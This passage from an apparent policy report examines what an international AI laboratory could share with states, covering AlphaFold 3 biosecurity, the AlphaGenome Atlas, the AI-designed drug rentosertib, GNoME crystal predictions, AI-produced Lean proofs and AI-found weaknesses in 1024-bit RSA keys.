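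The biosecurity argument for withholding the code was weaker. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* reports that *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, mentioned biosecurity among the factors the journal weighs in such decisions. But in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, the developers Griffin, Howard and colleagues describe consulting more than 50 experts, in fields from virology to national security, during AlphaFold's development. They concluded that the model could be released safely and did not materially increase risk compared with other easily available structure-prediction tools. They point out that AlphaFold cannot design a new protein, and expect it to help with neglected tropical diseases and pandemic preparation.

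They did see one safety use for the website. It let them try out screening by refusing a small number of viral protein sequences, as practice for more dangerous future models. This kind of filter works only while the model stays on the developer's machines. Griffin and colleagues also judged AlphaFold 3 against the tools available in 2024, and a model far ahead of everything else would not pass that comparison so easily.

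The company has since moved towards choosing its users. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that the company is expanding access to its models for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners, and classes these as low-risk restricted releases. Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that it would not launch a model that had reached a critical level of capability without appropriate safeguards, and that no model had reached that level yet.

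### AlphaGenome Atlas

Only about 2% of human DNA codes for proteins. Much of the rest helps control when and in which tissues genes are active, and changing one letter there can cause disease without altering any protein. AlphaMissense makes no predictions for these regions. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, takes a stretch of up to a million letters and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active a gene is in liver cells. It estimates the effect of a change by comparing its predictions for the original and altered DNA.

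The Atlas contains the results for every possible change of a single letter, about 9 billion in total. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) gives its size as one petabyte, or a million gigabytes, more than 30 times that of the AlphaFold database. A review by a genomics researcher (Switzerland Omics, 2026) reports an average of 27,000 predictions for each change. The Atlas also gives each change a summary called the AVI score, which combines AlphaGenome's predictions with those of AlphaMissense and with evidence about which parts of the genome have changed little during evolution. A score of 10 puts a change in the top 10% for predicted impact, 20 in the top 1% and 30 in the top 0.1%. The score is only a ranking, so a score of 20 does not mean a 99% chance of disease.

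The AVI score did better than CADD, an older ranking method, on past cases of rare disease in which doctors already knew the responsible variant. *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions* (Kahn, 2026) reports that researchers ranked all of each patient's candidate variants and checked whether the right one was in the top 50. It was there in 29.5% of cases with AVI and 12.5% with CADD. In about 70% of cases, then, a geneticist who checked AVI's first 50 candidates would still not have found the cause.

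The Atlas also helped to solve a new case, that of a patient with a severe form of epilepsy that earlier tests had not explained. The score pointed to a variant in DNM1, a gene important for the connections between brain cells. The underlying predictions suggested that the variant would make cells cut and join the gene's RNA in the wrong place, producing a protein 13 amino acids too long. Blood tests had been inconclusive because blood cells barely use that part of the gene. Laboratory experiments confirmed the prediction.

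But geneticists already had good tools for this sort of error. The Atlas team tested 796 variants of DNM1 in five cell lines and compared the results with several programs' predictions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, AlphaGenome scored 0.943 and two older specialised programs scored 0.940 and 0.939. The Atlas's main advantage here was that a single search covered many kinds of damage, so nobody had to suspect this one beforehand.

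The test on healthy variation was much larger. Gareth Hawkes, a geneticist at the University of Exeter, used the genomes of more than 54,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study, to look for rare variants outside the protein-coding DNA that affect the levels of 2,028 proteins in the blood. So few people carry each rare variant that geneticists test them in groups, but the harmless variants in a group obscure the effects of the others. By keeping only the variants with the largest predicted effects, Hawkes found 22% more associations. In one region the filter cut 526 variants to four. Switzerland Omics considers this good evidence that the Atlas helps researchers find the right variants, but says it doesn't confirm the predicted mechanism for any particular variant.

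Žiga Avsec, who leads Google DeepMind's genomics work, told Kahn that the predictions are less accurate overall than AlphaFold's protein structures. They are good for some kinds of variant but can miss effects in enhancers, stretches of DNA that can increase a gene's activity from far away. Switzerland Omics would like the team to choose variants whose effects nobody knows and commit to its predictions before measuring what happens in cells. This seems a fair request for a table with 9 billion entries, most of which no one will ever test by experiment.

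### Free for universities, paid for companies

Academics can use the Atlas for free through a website. Companies, even Isomorphic Labs, will need a licence from Google Cloud. At the September launch the licence was due "soon", and The Next Web (2026) noted that Google DeepMind had published no prices. The AlphaFold database, by contrast, has always been open to companies. Separate terms for academics and companies would matter to a state that had joined a treaty in the hope of new medicines, because companies do most drug development. If a laboratory gave its results only to universities, the state would have to negotiate a second deal for its industry.

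The AlphaGenome model was already free for academic research when the Atlas appeared, and companies could pay to use it through Google Cloud. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* forbids academics to pass the model to any commercial organisation, though companies may benefit indirectly from published papers. Such a term would do little to stop a government that wanted the weights badly enough to break it.

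Academics still welcomed the table. Jonathan Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, says in Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* that his laboratory can now look everything up instead of computing it. EMBL-EBI is adding the AVI score to its widely used tool for interpreting variants. Most of these researchers could have run the model themselves but preferred not to, as with AlphaFold 2.

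### When a database can replace a model

A database can replace a model only if someone can list every question in advance. This is easy for single-letter changes to human DNA. The genome has about 3 billion letters, and each can change into any of three others, which makes about 9 billion possible changes. The Atlas's one petabyte averages about 111 kilobytes per change.

Many diseases involve more than one change, and the effect of two together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. There are about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose two positions out of 3 billion, and each pair of positions allows 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of new letters, which makes about 4 × 10¹⁹ pairs of changes. At 111 kilobytes each, they would fill about 4.5 billion petabytes. The file of AVI summary scores for all single changes takes up 88.5 gigabytes, or about ten bytes per change. Storing only that score for each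 pair would still take about 400,000 petabytes.

A laboratory would leave out most pairs, because two letters on different chromosomes seldom affect each other directly. If it stored only pairs of changes within 100 letters of each other, there would be 2.7 × 10¹², 300 times the number of single changes. The full predictions would fill 300 petabytes, which a large technology company could afford. Sets of three changes within the same distance would take more than 40,000 petabytes. Each further change multiplies the total again, so leaving out distant combinations only delays the point at which there are too many to store.

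The laboratory could not cover new patients by storing the combinations already seen in real people, because every patient's genome is a new combination. The Atlas team did something similar with insertions and deletions, where letters are added or lost, by scoring only the more than 100 million that researchers had observed. But each entry in the Atlas describes a single change to the reference genome, while a typical person differs from it at four to five million places. A doctor who wants a prediction for one patient's whole genome needs someone to run the model.

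Even selection doesn't help with new designs. Each position in a protein can hold any of 20 kinds of amino acid, so a protein 100 amino acids long has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Chemists often put the number of possible drug-like molecules at about 10⁶⁰. This is why the restrictions on AlphaFold 3 hurt drug researchers most. Google DeepMind could in principle have stored a prediction for every pair of human proteins, but not for every molecule a chemist might invent. The 20,000 human proteins make only about 200 million pairs, roughly the number of entries in the AlphaFold database.

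The laboratory would have to answer such questions after they arrived, and under output-only sharing its staff would check each answer before sending it. That is feasible for a few hundred important requests a year. But if the roughly 1,000 people who signed the AlphaFold 3 letter had each used the later quota of 20 predictions a day, staff would have had to check about 20,000 answers a day.

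## Drug candidates and new materials: rentosertib and GNoME

If a state commissioned a new drug molecule, the AI's work would end once the laboratory had sent it, but the state would still be years away from having a medicine. Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for lung scarring, is an example of this delay. AI chose both the protein it acts on and the shape of the molecule, and doctors are now testing it in the last stage of trials. New materials have a similar problem, as Google DeepMind found when it published hundreds of thousands of crystals predicted by its GNoME system.

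### How AI found rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) gradually scars the lungs, for reasons doctors don't understand. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* lists three approved drugs, all of which only slow the disease.

The first step was to choose a target, the protein the drug would act on. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), its program PandaOmics ranked possible targets using molecular measurements from scarred tissue, networks of known interactions between genes, the text of papers and patents, and a score for each protein's link to ageing. An enzyme called TNIK ranked highest among the proteins of its type. Cancer researchers already knew TNIK well, but nobody had tried to treat fibrosis by blocking it.

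A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules that might block TNIK. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the intended design as a molecule that forms hydrogen bonds with one particular amino acid in the enzyme and pushes a water-repelling part into a deep pocket nearby. Chemists still had to make and test the candidates. Insilico says it typically makes 60 to 200 molecules per project and chooses one to develop after 12 to 18 months, compared with two and a half to four years by traditional methods.

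### The trials

New drugs go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 checks safety and dosage in a small group, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase 3 tests it on a larger scale. Insilico took 30 months from the start of the project to the first human tests, which it ran in Australia, New Zealand and China.

*AI Meets IPF*, an account by the company's scientists, describes the Phase 2a trial. Doctors at 22 sites in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses of rentosertib (18 patients each) or a placebo (17 patients). Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting which treatment. After 12 weeks the doctors measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which normally declines as IPF gets worse. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by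 20.3 in the placebo group.

A drug that restores lost lung function would be a real advance, but the groups were so small that the result could be luck. The 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of uncertainty, ran from a gain of 10.9 to a gain of 185.9 millilitres for the high-dose group, and from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6 for the placebo group. A rough calculation from these figures puts the difference between the groups at about −10 to +250 millilitres, a range that barely includes zero. This uncertainty is not a fault in the trial, whose main purpose was to test safety. Zuojun Xu, who led the trial, said in a statement from Insilico Medicine that larger studies would have to confirm the findings.

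The safety results were mixed too. *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver injury or dysfunction, four of whom were also taking nintedanib, one of the approved drugs. Only 12 of the 18 patients (67%) on the highest dose completed the course, compared with 88% on placebo.

Companies often run a second, larger Phase 2 trial at this point to settle the dose. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico chose to skip that trial in China. In September 2026, the company announced that it had treated the first patient in Phase 3. This trial will compare one daily dose with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks, long enough to see whether the early gain lasts.

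Insilico expects to enrol the last patient by November 2028, report first results by December 2029 and win approval by September 2030, according to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026). Approval would then come almost eleven years after PandaOmics picked out TNIK at the end of 2019. Alex Zhavoronkov, the chief executive, says AI speeds up the work before the trials, but afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic". An AI that designed the molecule in a second would have brought the expected approval date forward by about a year and a half at most.

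### How many candidates become medicines

Most candidates never get as far as rentosertib has. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) followed 10,954 development programmes, each testing one drug against one disease, between 2014 and 2023. It found that 47.3% of programmes in Phase 1 passed, as did 28% in Phase 2 and 55% in Phase 3, and that regulators approved 91.8% of applications. Multiplied together, these rates give a drug entering Phase 1 a 6.7% chance of being approved.

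Suppose that an international laboratory gives a state 100 drug candidates that have not yet gone through animal testing. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimate that 68% of candidates at this stage go on to human trials. They also estimate the cost of each stage in 2018 dollars. Combining their figures with Citeline's pass rates gives the following:

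| Stage | Candidates entering | Chance of passing | Cost per candidate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 100 | 68% | $11.8 million | $1,180 million |
| Phase 1 | 68 | 47.3% | $7.1 million | $483 million |
| Phase 2 | 32 | 28% | $21 million | $675 million |
| Phase 3 | 9 | 55% | $89.3 million | $804 million |
| Regulator's review | 5 | 91.8% | $2.6 million | $13 million |

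The state would get four or five medicines for about $3.2 billion, or roughly $700 million each. This excludes the cost of capital, which is what the money could have earned elsewhere during the wait. That wait is almost ten years by Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, but it may now be longer. Human trials alone took an average of ten years for programmes that finished in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Adding the 31 months that Sertkaya and colleagues allow for animal and laboratory tests brings the total to more than twelve and a half years.

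Drug candidates from an advanced AI might do better than average. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-assisted drugs from small companies passed Phase 1 in 75% of cases, far more often than other drugs from similar companies, though the sample was small. In Phase 2, the AI-assisted drugs did no better than the other drugs. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes the same pattern in an earlier set of AI-discovered molecules and offers a sensible explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule behaves well in the body, which AI has learned to predict. Phase 2 tests whether blocking the target helps patients, which depends on biology that nobody understands well enough.

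Even the 75% is less impressive than it looks, since Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives a Phase 1 rate of over 75% for the whole industry in 2006–08. If the state's 100 candidates passed Phase 1 at that rate and the other rates stayed the same, it would get about seven medicines for $4 billion. The total cost rises because more drugs reach the expensive later trials. An AI that understood disease well enough to double the Phase 2 rate as well would produce about 14 medicines, so a far more capable laboratory might be worth more than today's evidence suggests. It would still have to wait for patients to enrol and for trials to show how their lungs changed.

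No AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, which should get a decision in early 2027, although people disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered. Other candidates have failed. Buntz lists a cancer drug from Exscientia and a dermatitis drug from BenevolentAI, and *AI in Drug Discovery* lists REC-994, which Recursion Pharmaceuticals found to have limited effect.

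Success rates and costs also vary widely between diseases. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that drugs against infections have a 15.5% chance of going from animal tests to approval, compared with 8.5% for all drugs and 4.1% for cancer drugs. An approved drug against an infection also costs less than half the average to develop, including failures and the cost of capital. A drug against a local parasite would therefore be a better bet for a health ministry than a cancer cure, which is a common example in proposals for a single laboratory.

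### A formula, a licence or the finished medicine

Besides sending candidates, the laboratory could publish a molecule's formula, license a patented drug to manufacturers, or deliver the finished medicine.

The COVID Moonshot tried the first approach. In March 2020 an international group of scientists invited anyone to propose molecules that would block the main protease, an enzyme that the COVID-19 virus needs to multiply. They received more than 18,000 designs, used machine learning to help plan how to make the promising ones, and made over 2,400 compounds. They published the results as they went and took out no patents, so in principle any company in any country could have developed the molecules.

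The project then moved slowly. Its chemists had to redesign their best compound because it might damage DNA and the body broke it down too quickly, and by 2025 no Moonshot molecule had entered human trials. But the Japanese drug company Shionogi used the group's published protein structures when it developed its own drug, ensitrelvir, which Japan authorised in November 2022. A company that already had chemists, trial sites and factories therefore got a medicine out of the open data before the volunteers did. Companies may also hesitate to spend hundreds of millions on trials of a published formula if competitors can copy the drug as soon as it succeeds. Governments or charities would probably have to pay for the trials instead.

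Licensing works better for countries without a drug industry. Lenacapavir is an injection that protects against HIV for six months. Its American maker, Gilead, charges about $28,000 a year for it in the United States. In October 2024 Gilead allowed six manufacturers in India, Egypt and Pakistan to make generic versions for 120 mostly poorer countries without paying royalties. Two of the manufacturers have since agreed with charities and health agencies to sell it for $40 a year from 2027. None of the 120 countries needs its own factory, because the six companies can supply them all.

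But Gilead's licences for lenacapavir did not cover Argentina, Brazil, Mexico or Peru, although people in all four had taken part in the trials. Gilead regarded them as countries that could pay more. Middle-income countries often don't qualify for the cheap version of a drug and can't afford the expensive one for everyone who needs it. A treaty laboratory could license its drugs for every member. It could also exclude states that refused to join, which it couldn't do after publishing the formula. Lenacapavir shows that a patent holder can enforce a list of eligible countries, at least while manufacturers want to keep their licences.

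Until generic versions arrive, Gilead is supplying the finished drug at no profit through the Global Fund, an international health fund, and the American government's HIV programme. The initial plan was to reach up to two million people over three years, and the first doses arrived in Eswatini and Zambia in November 2025. Of the three things a state could receive, the finished drug is the most useful, because a clinic needs only staff who can test for HIV and give an injection. It is also the easiest to take away. The United States declined to pay for doses for South Africa, which has more people living with HIV than any other country, saying that South Africa could afford to buy its own. South Africa got its first supplies through the Global Fund instead.

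Supplying the finished drug requires the least of the recipient but gives the supplier the most control. A state that has closed its AI programme would have reason to dislike this, since the supplier could stop shipments during a dispute. It would be safer with a licence, especially one that the laboratory couldn't cancel and that let the state's own companies make the drug.

### GNoME's predicted crystals

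New materials might interest governments even more than medicines, because better batteries, magnets and chips would help their industries and armies. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (November 2023), Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which they judged stable.

A crystal is a solid whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. It counts as stable here if rearranging its atoms into other known crystals wouldn't lower their energy. Suppose a crystal contains lithium, iron and oxygen. If a mixture of lithium oxide and iron oxide with the same atoms has lower energy, the crystal may eventually break down into that mixture or never form. Whether GNoME classes a crystal as stable therefore depends on which other crystals it knows about. All 2.2 million crystals were stable when compared with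 those in earlier databases, but most were not when compared with the other crystals GNoME had found, which left the 380,000.

Before GNoME, scientists had identified about 48,000 stable crystals. GNoME produced new candidates mainly by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimated the energy of each candidate, and the team checked the most promising ones with a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics. The team then trained the network on the results and repeated the cycle. The share of checked candidates that the calculation found to be stable rose from under 6% to over 80%.

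Google DeepMind published GNoME's stable structures for non-commercial use but did not release the trained model, which made the release close to output-only sharing. Each entry gives the positions of the atoms, but not how to make the crystal or, in most cases, what it would be good for. The calculations also assume absolute zero and perfect order. Even if every entry were right, a recipient would still have a very long list of materials to try.

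In 2024, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined samples of the list. They found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known crystals. Thousands contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements too scarce to be practical in commercial products. Cheetham and Seshadri thought the list must contain some striking new compounds but had not yet found any. They also objected to calling the entries "materials" before anyone had shown a use for them.

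Google DeepMind stood by the paper and pointed out that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. This is good evidence that GNoME can recognise crystals that exist, but weaker evidence of benefit, because those laboratories made them without GNoME's help. The critics are persuasive about usefulness, which Merchant and colleagues had only begun to examine, for example by listing 528 possible lithium conductors for batteries. They are less persuasive if they mean that the work has no value, since a chemist with a particular need can filter the predicted crystals by element and structure, much as a geneticist uses the AlphaGenome Atlas.

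### The A-Lab and the dispute over new materials

On the day the GNoME paper appeared, Szymanski, Ceder and colleagues at Berkeley described a robotic laboratory that seemed to close the gap between predicting a material and making it. The A-Lab tried to make 58 predicted compounds that its software had no record of anyone making. The team took these targets from the Materials Project, a public database, and checked their stability against Google DeepMind's data. For each compound, software trained on published recipes chose the starting powders. Robots mixed them, heated them in a furnace and examined the product with X-rays. Another program analyzed the X-ray pattern to determine whether the product was the intended compound. If it wasn't, the system tried a different recipe. The team reported making 41 of the compounds in 17 days.

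Other chemists soon doubted the last step. Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton re-examined the X-ray data with colleagues, and in 2024 concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In about two thirds of the claimed successes, they thought, the robot had probably made an already known, disordered version of the predicted compound. Each metal in a predicted crystal has its own fixed positions, but two similar metals in a real crystal may share the same positions at random, and the X-ray patterns of the two versions can look almost identical. The prediction software didn't account for the disordered versions, and the analysis software didn't distinguish them from the ordered ones.

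Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, conceded that a human expert could analyse the patterns better, but argued that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a fair description of the engineering, since the laboratory did work for 17 days with little human help, but it doesn't show that the materials were new. The title of the paper in *Nature* now refers to "inorganic" instead of "novel" materials.

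The same thing happened with Microsoft's MatterGen, which proposes crystals that should have the properties a user asks for. In January 2025 its developers reported making one of them, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measuring its stiffness at within about 20% of the value they had asked for. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that it was a known disordered compound and that the ordinary version was already in MatterGen's training data. An international laboratory that rewarded states with lists of "new" materials would need chemists to check them first, because otherwise the recipients' chemists would do so in public.

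No product made from a GNoME crystal seems to have reached the market by late 2026. Three years is a short time in this field. A battery manufacturer, for example, has to test whether a material survives thousands of charges, whether it reacts with the other parts and whether a factory can make it by the tonne at an acceptable price. As with rentosertib, the prediction was quick, but the testing and development that follow still take about as long as they always did.

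### Who has the downstream capacity

A small number of companies and countries can do this later work. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) found that 20 of 268 drug developers publicly traded in the United States accounted for 80.8% of clinical trial activity in 2019. The smaller companies paid 38% more for each month a patient spent in a trial. A state starting from nothing would presumably pay even more, and would also have to find doctors with trial experience and train a regulator.

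Approval in one country doesn't make a medicine available in others. Companies launched 79 medicines with new active ingredients in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). The United States got 53 of them, and 30 were available only in China. The industries that use new materials are also unevenly spread, as China makes most of the world's batteries and refines most of its rare earths. A laboratory that sent the same 100 drug candidates and the same list of crystals to every member would therefore help the United States, China, Japan and a few European countries the most. India would benefit from any drug that others had already tested, because its factories can make it cheaply.

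The laboratory could improve on this by paying for the trials itself. If 100 member states shared the $3.2 billion in the worked example equally, each would pay $32 million over about a decade and receive the right to make or buy four or five new medicines. Many health ministries could afford that, but almost none could afford to test 100 candidates alone. New medicines are also much closer to what states want than drug candidates are, although the first would arrive after a government that joined the treaty today had left office.

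The need for downstream capacity also limits who can misuse an output, but this protection is weaker for molecules than it appears from the figures. Most of the $3.2 billion is spent testing whether a drug helps patients without harming them. Someone making a poison needs only the chemistry and can skip those tests, so the expense is a much smaller obstacle to them than to a health ministry.

Materials offer better protection, because making a stronger alloy for a missile takes the same furnaces, purity and testing as making one for an aircraft engine. But the states with that equipment are mostly the ones whose military power worries their rivals. Some materials already fall under export controls for this reason. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states on trade in arms and dual-use goods, covers certain alloys, composites and superconductors, along with the technology for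 making them. It exempts information already in the public domain, so a laboratory that could run into these controls by sending a recipe privately to one government could avoid them by publishing it.

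## Mathematical proofs and code-breaking methods

A mathematical proof can be used as soon as it is shared, whereas a drug candidate needs years of trials before anyone benefits from it. A proof also doesn't expire, is free to copy, and can be used without a factory. If it is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, readers don't have to trust the author because a computer can check it. Proofs would therefore be among the easiest products for an international laboratory to share. But mathematics also includes methods that anyone with a computer can run, and some of these could be used to break codes. In 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

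### The proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of results that its models had produced. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, puts the number of papers at 376. Later that month the company published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A wave can peak very high for a moment but can't stay that concentrated for long, and the conjecture gives an exact limit on its concentration averaged over time. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little space a needle needs to turn round. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

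Such results can be very cheap to produce. OpenAI's earlier *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the company's customer prices.

In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. These machines use quantum physics to solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains that the big speedups usually rely on a rare pattern in the input. For example, Peter Shor's quantum method for factoring large numbers exploits a hidden repetition. Researchers wanted to know whether a quantum computer could achieve equally big speedups on random inputs, which almost never contain such patterns.

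When a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial in those bits, with degree at most twice the number of times the computer reads the input. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that every such polynomial, unless it is nearly constant, has at least one bit with considerable influence on its value. If they are right, an ordinary computer could read that bit, put its value into the polynomial, find the next influential bit and repeat. After enough reads the polynomial would barely vary, so the ordinary computer could predict the quantum computer's answer on most inputs. If the quantum computer needs 1,000 reads, the ordinary one would need at most some fixed power of 1,000, rather than something like 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

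PSI's system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, points out that the proof rules out speedups most experts never expected and won't change how anyone builds a quantum computer. A state that receives this proof learns something important about computing but gains no new capability.

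### What Lean checks

A Lean proof consists of many small steps, each of which must follow by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms or earlier steps. A short program, the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. Experts have inspected the kernel closely, and some have written their own checkers to compare with it. A government could therefore check a proof on its own computers, even if it thought the laboratory was lying.

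Without such a check, even experts can be wrong for a while. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson welcomed it before he had studied it carefully, partly because its 19 pages looked clear and approachable. The proof contained a mistake. OpenAI still had to rely on feedback from experts in February 2026, when it submitted ordinary written proofs for a set of research problems called First Proof, and it could say only that at least five of its attempts were probably correct.

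Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture requires a single formula that takes any polynomial's degree and variance and gives a minimum influence that at least one of its bits must have. If the formal statement allowed a different formula for each polynomial, it would be trivial to prove, because every nonconstant polynomial has a bit with some influence, and the formula could be chosen to give a minimum below it. In English the two versions differ mainly in the order of a few words, and Lean would accept a correct proof of either.

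Lean's conventions can also mislead a careless reader. Its standard library defines 1 divided by 0 as 0, and 2 − 3 is also 0 if the author has declared the numbers to be natural numbers. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean. A reader should also use Lean to list the axioms behind a proof, because an author can add a false axiom or leave a step unproved.

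Someone who understands the subject has to read the definitions and the final statement, which is much less work than reading the whole proof. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026), AI models wrote the statement, the draft paper and the Lean proof for the Aaronson-Ambainis result. David Turturean, who built PSI's system, reviewed the paper and took responsibility for its correctness. A Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу, яку не могли розв’язати* (2026), adds that Jim Halverson also checked the proof and the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined its Lean version.

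None of this helps if the laboratory announces a theorem but withholds the proof. OpenAI did this for a time in September 2026, when it told reporters that a model had settled a famous question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Next Web contrasts OpenAI with the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on related problems and published Lean proofs that anyone could check.

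### Whether finished proofs satisfy mathematicians

Even researchers who badly wanted an answer may feel ambivalent when an AI supplies it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes "a complicated mix of feelings" after OpenAI settled a problem he had spent a couple of years on as a student. He begins with "Wow" and says he cares deeply about the answers.

Results also arrive faster than people can understand them. Aaronson wrote in early November that he couldn't possibly write about every major result. By the end of that month, according to Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, already felt like old news. If an expert needed two weeks to understand each of OpenAI's 376 papers, reading them all would take more than 14 years. Mathematicians can divide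 this work, but someone still has to understand each proof before it can help people prove other theorems.

Some mathematicians have started to explain proofs found by AI. After an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry in May 2026, outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it, according to OpenAI. Four Stanford researchers who had solved a special case of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture are preparing a shorter account of PSI's proof for specialists. An international laboratory could pay for such explanations or have its AI write them, and countries with few mathematicians would need them most.

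But many mathematicians also want to work with the AI. Willison (2026) quotes a description of "big mathematics", the mathematician Terence Tao's term for large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. Under output-only sharing, a mathematician in Lagos could read the laboratory's proofs but couldn't use its AI to try out an idea. The biologists who protested about AlphaFold 3 had much the same objection. Few governments would close an AI programme in exchange for a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, especially when they could read the proof without signing an agreement.

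### Theorems and methods

Sharing mathematics transfers capability mainly when it gives people a procedure they can run. For example, if an odd number *p* is prime, dividing 2^(*p*−1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. A computer can run this test on a 600-digit number in under a second, but nobody has published a practical way to factor a well-chosen number of that size on today's computers.

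A proof that a large number has factors is harmless, but a fast method for finding those factors would break some of the world's most common encryption. Lean, a program that checks proofs, could verify a proof that the method works just as well as it could verify the harmless one. A laboratory therefore can't decide whether a result is safe to share by checking that its proof is correct.

Some results include both a method and a theorem about the limits of any method. The school method for multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows each takes about *n*³ multiplications. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen showed that about *n*^2.81 is enough. OpenAI's October release lowered the exponent to 9/4, and in November the company proved that no method can do better. The November theorem doesn't give anyone a faster program, but the October method might. For tables with 10,000 rows, it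 would reduce 10¹² steps to 10⁹ if everything except the exponent stayed the same. However, such methods often require so much extra work that they are slower on every table people actually use.

If engineers did make the new method practical, a state could train a larger model without exceeding the treaty's ceiling on the number of operations, because training an AI consists largely of multiplying such tables. A laboratory that published the method as ordinary mathematics would therefore weaken its own monopoly.

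Theorems about the limits of attacks can also help defenders. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, sees AI as an opportunity to discover the minimum work an attacker needs to break an encryption system (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). A proof that no attack can succeed in less than a billion years would be an excellent result for the laboratory to send to everyone.

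Publishing hundreds of thousands of Lean proofs would help other states build their own AI mathematician, even if the theorems themselves were harmless. Developers already train theorem-proving models on such proofs, because Lean's checker guarantees that every example is correct. AlphaFold's structures similarly helped to train new protein models.

### Weaknesses in encryption

A website that uses the RSA system publishes the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it. RSA relies on factoring the product being slow, and nobody has proved that it has to be. Pimpale (2026) explains in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that this kind of encryption depends on mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn.

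In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found two ways to make 1024-bit RSA keys easier to attack. The number of bits is the length of the published product of two primes. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. The shorter keys are left over from older systems, so the obvious defence is to replace them.

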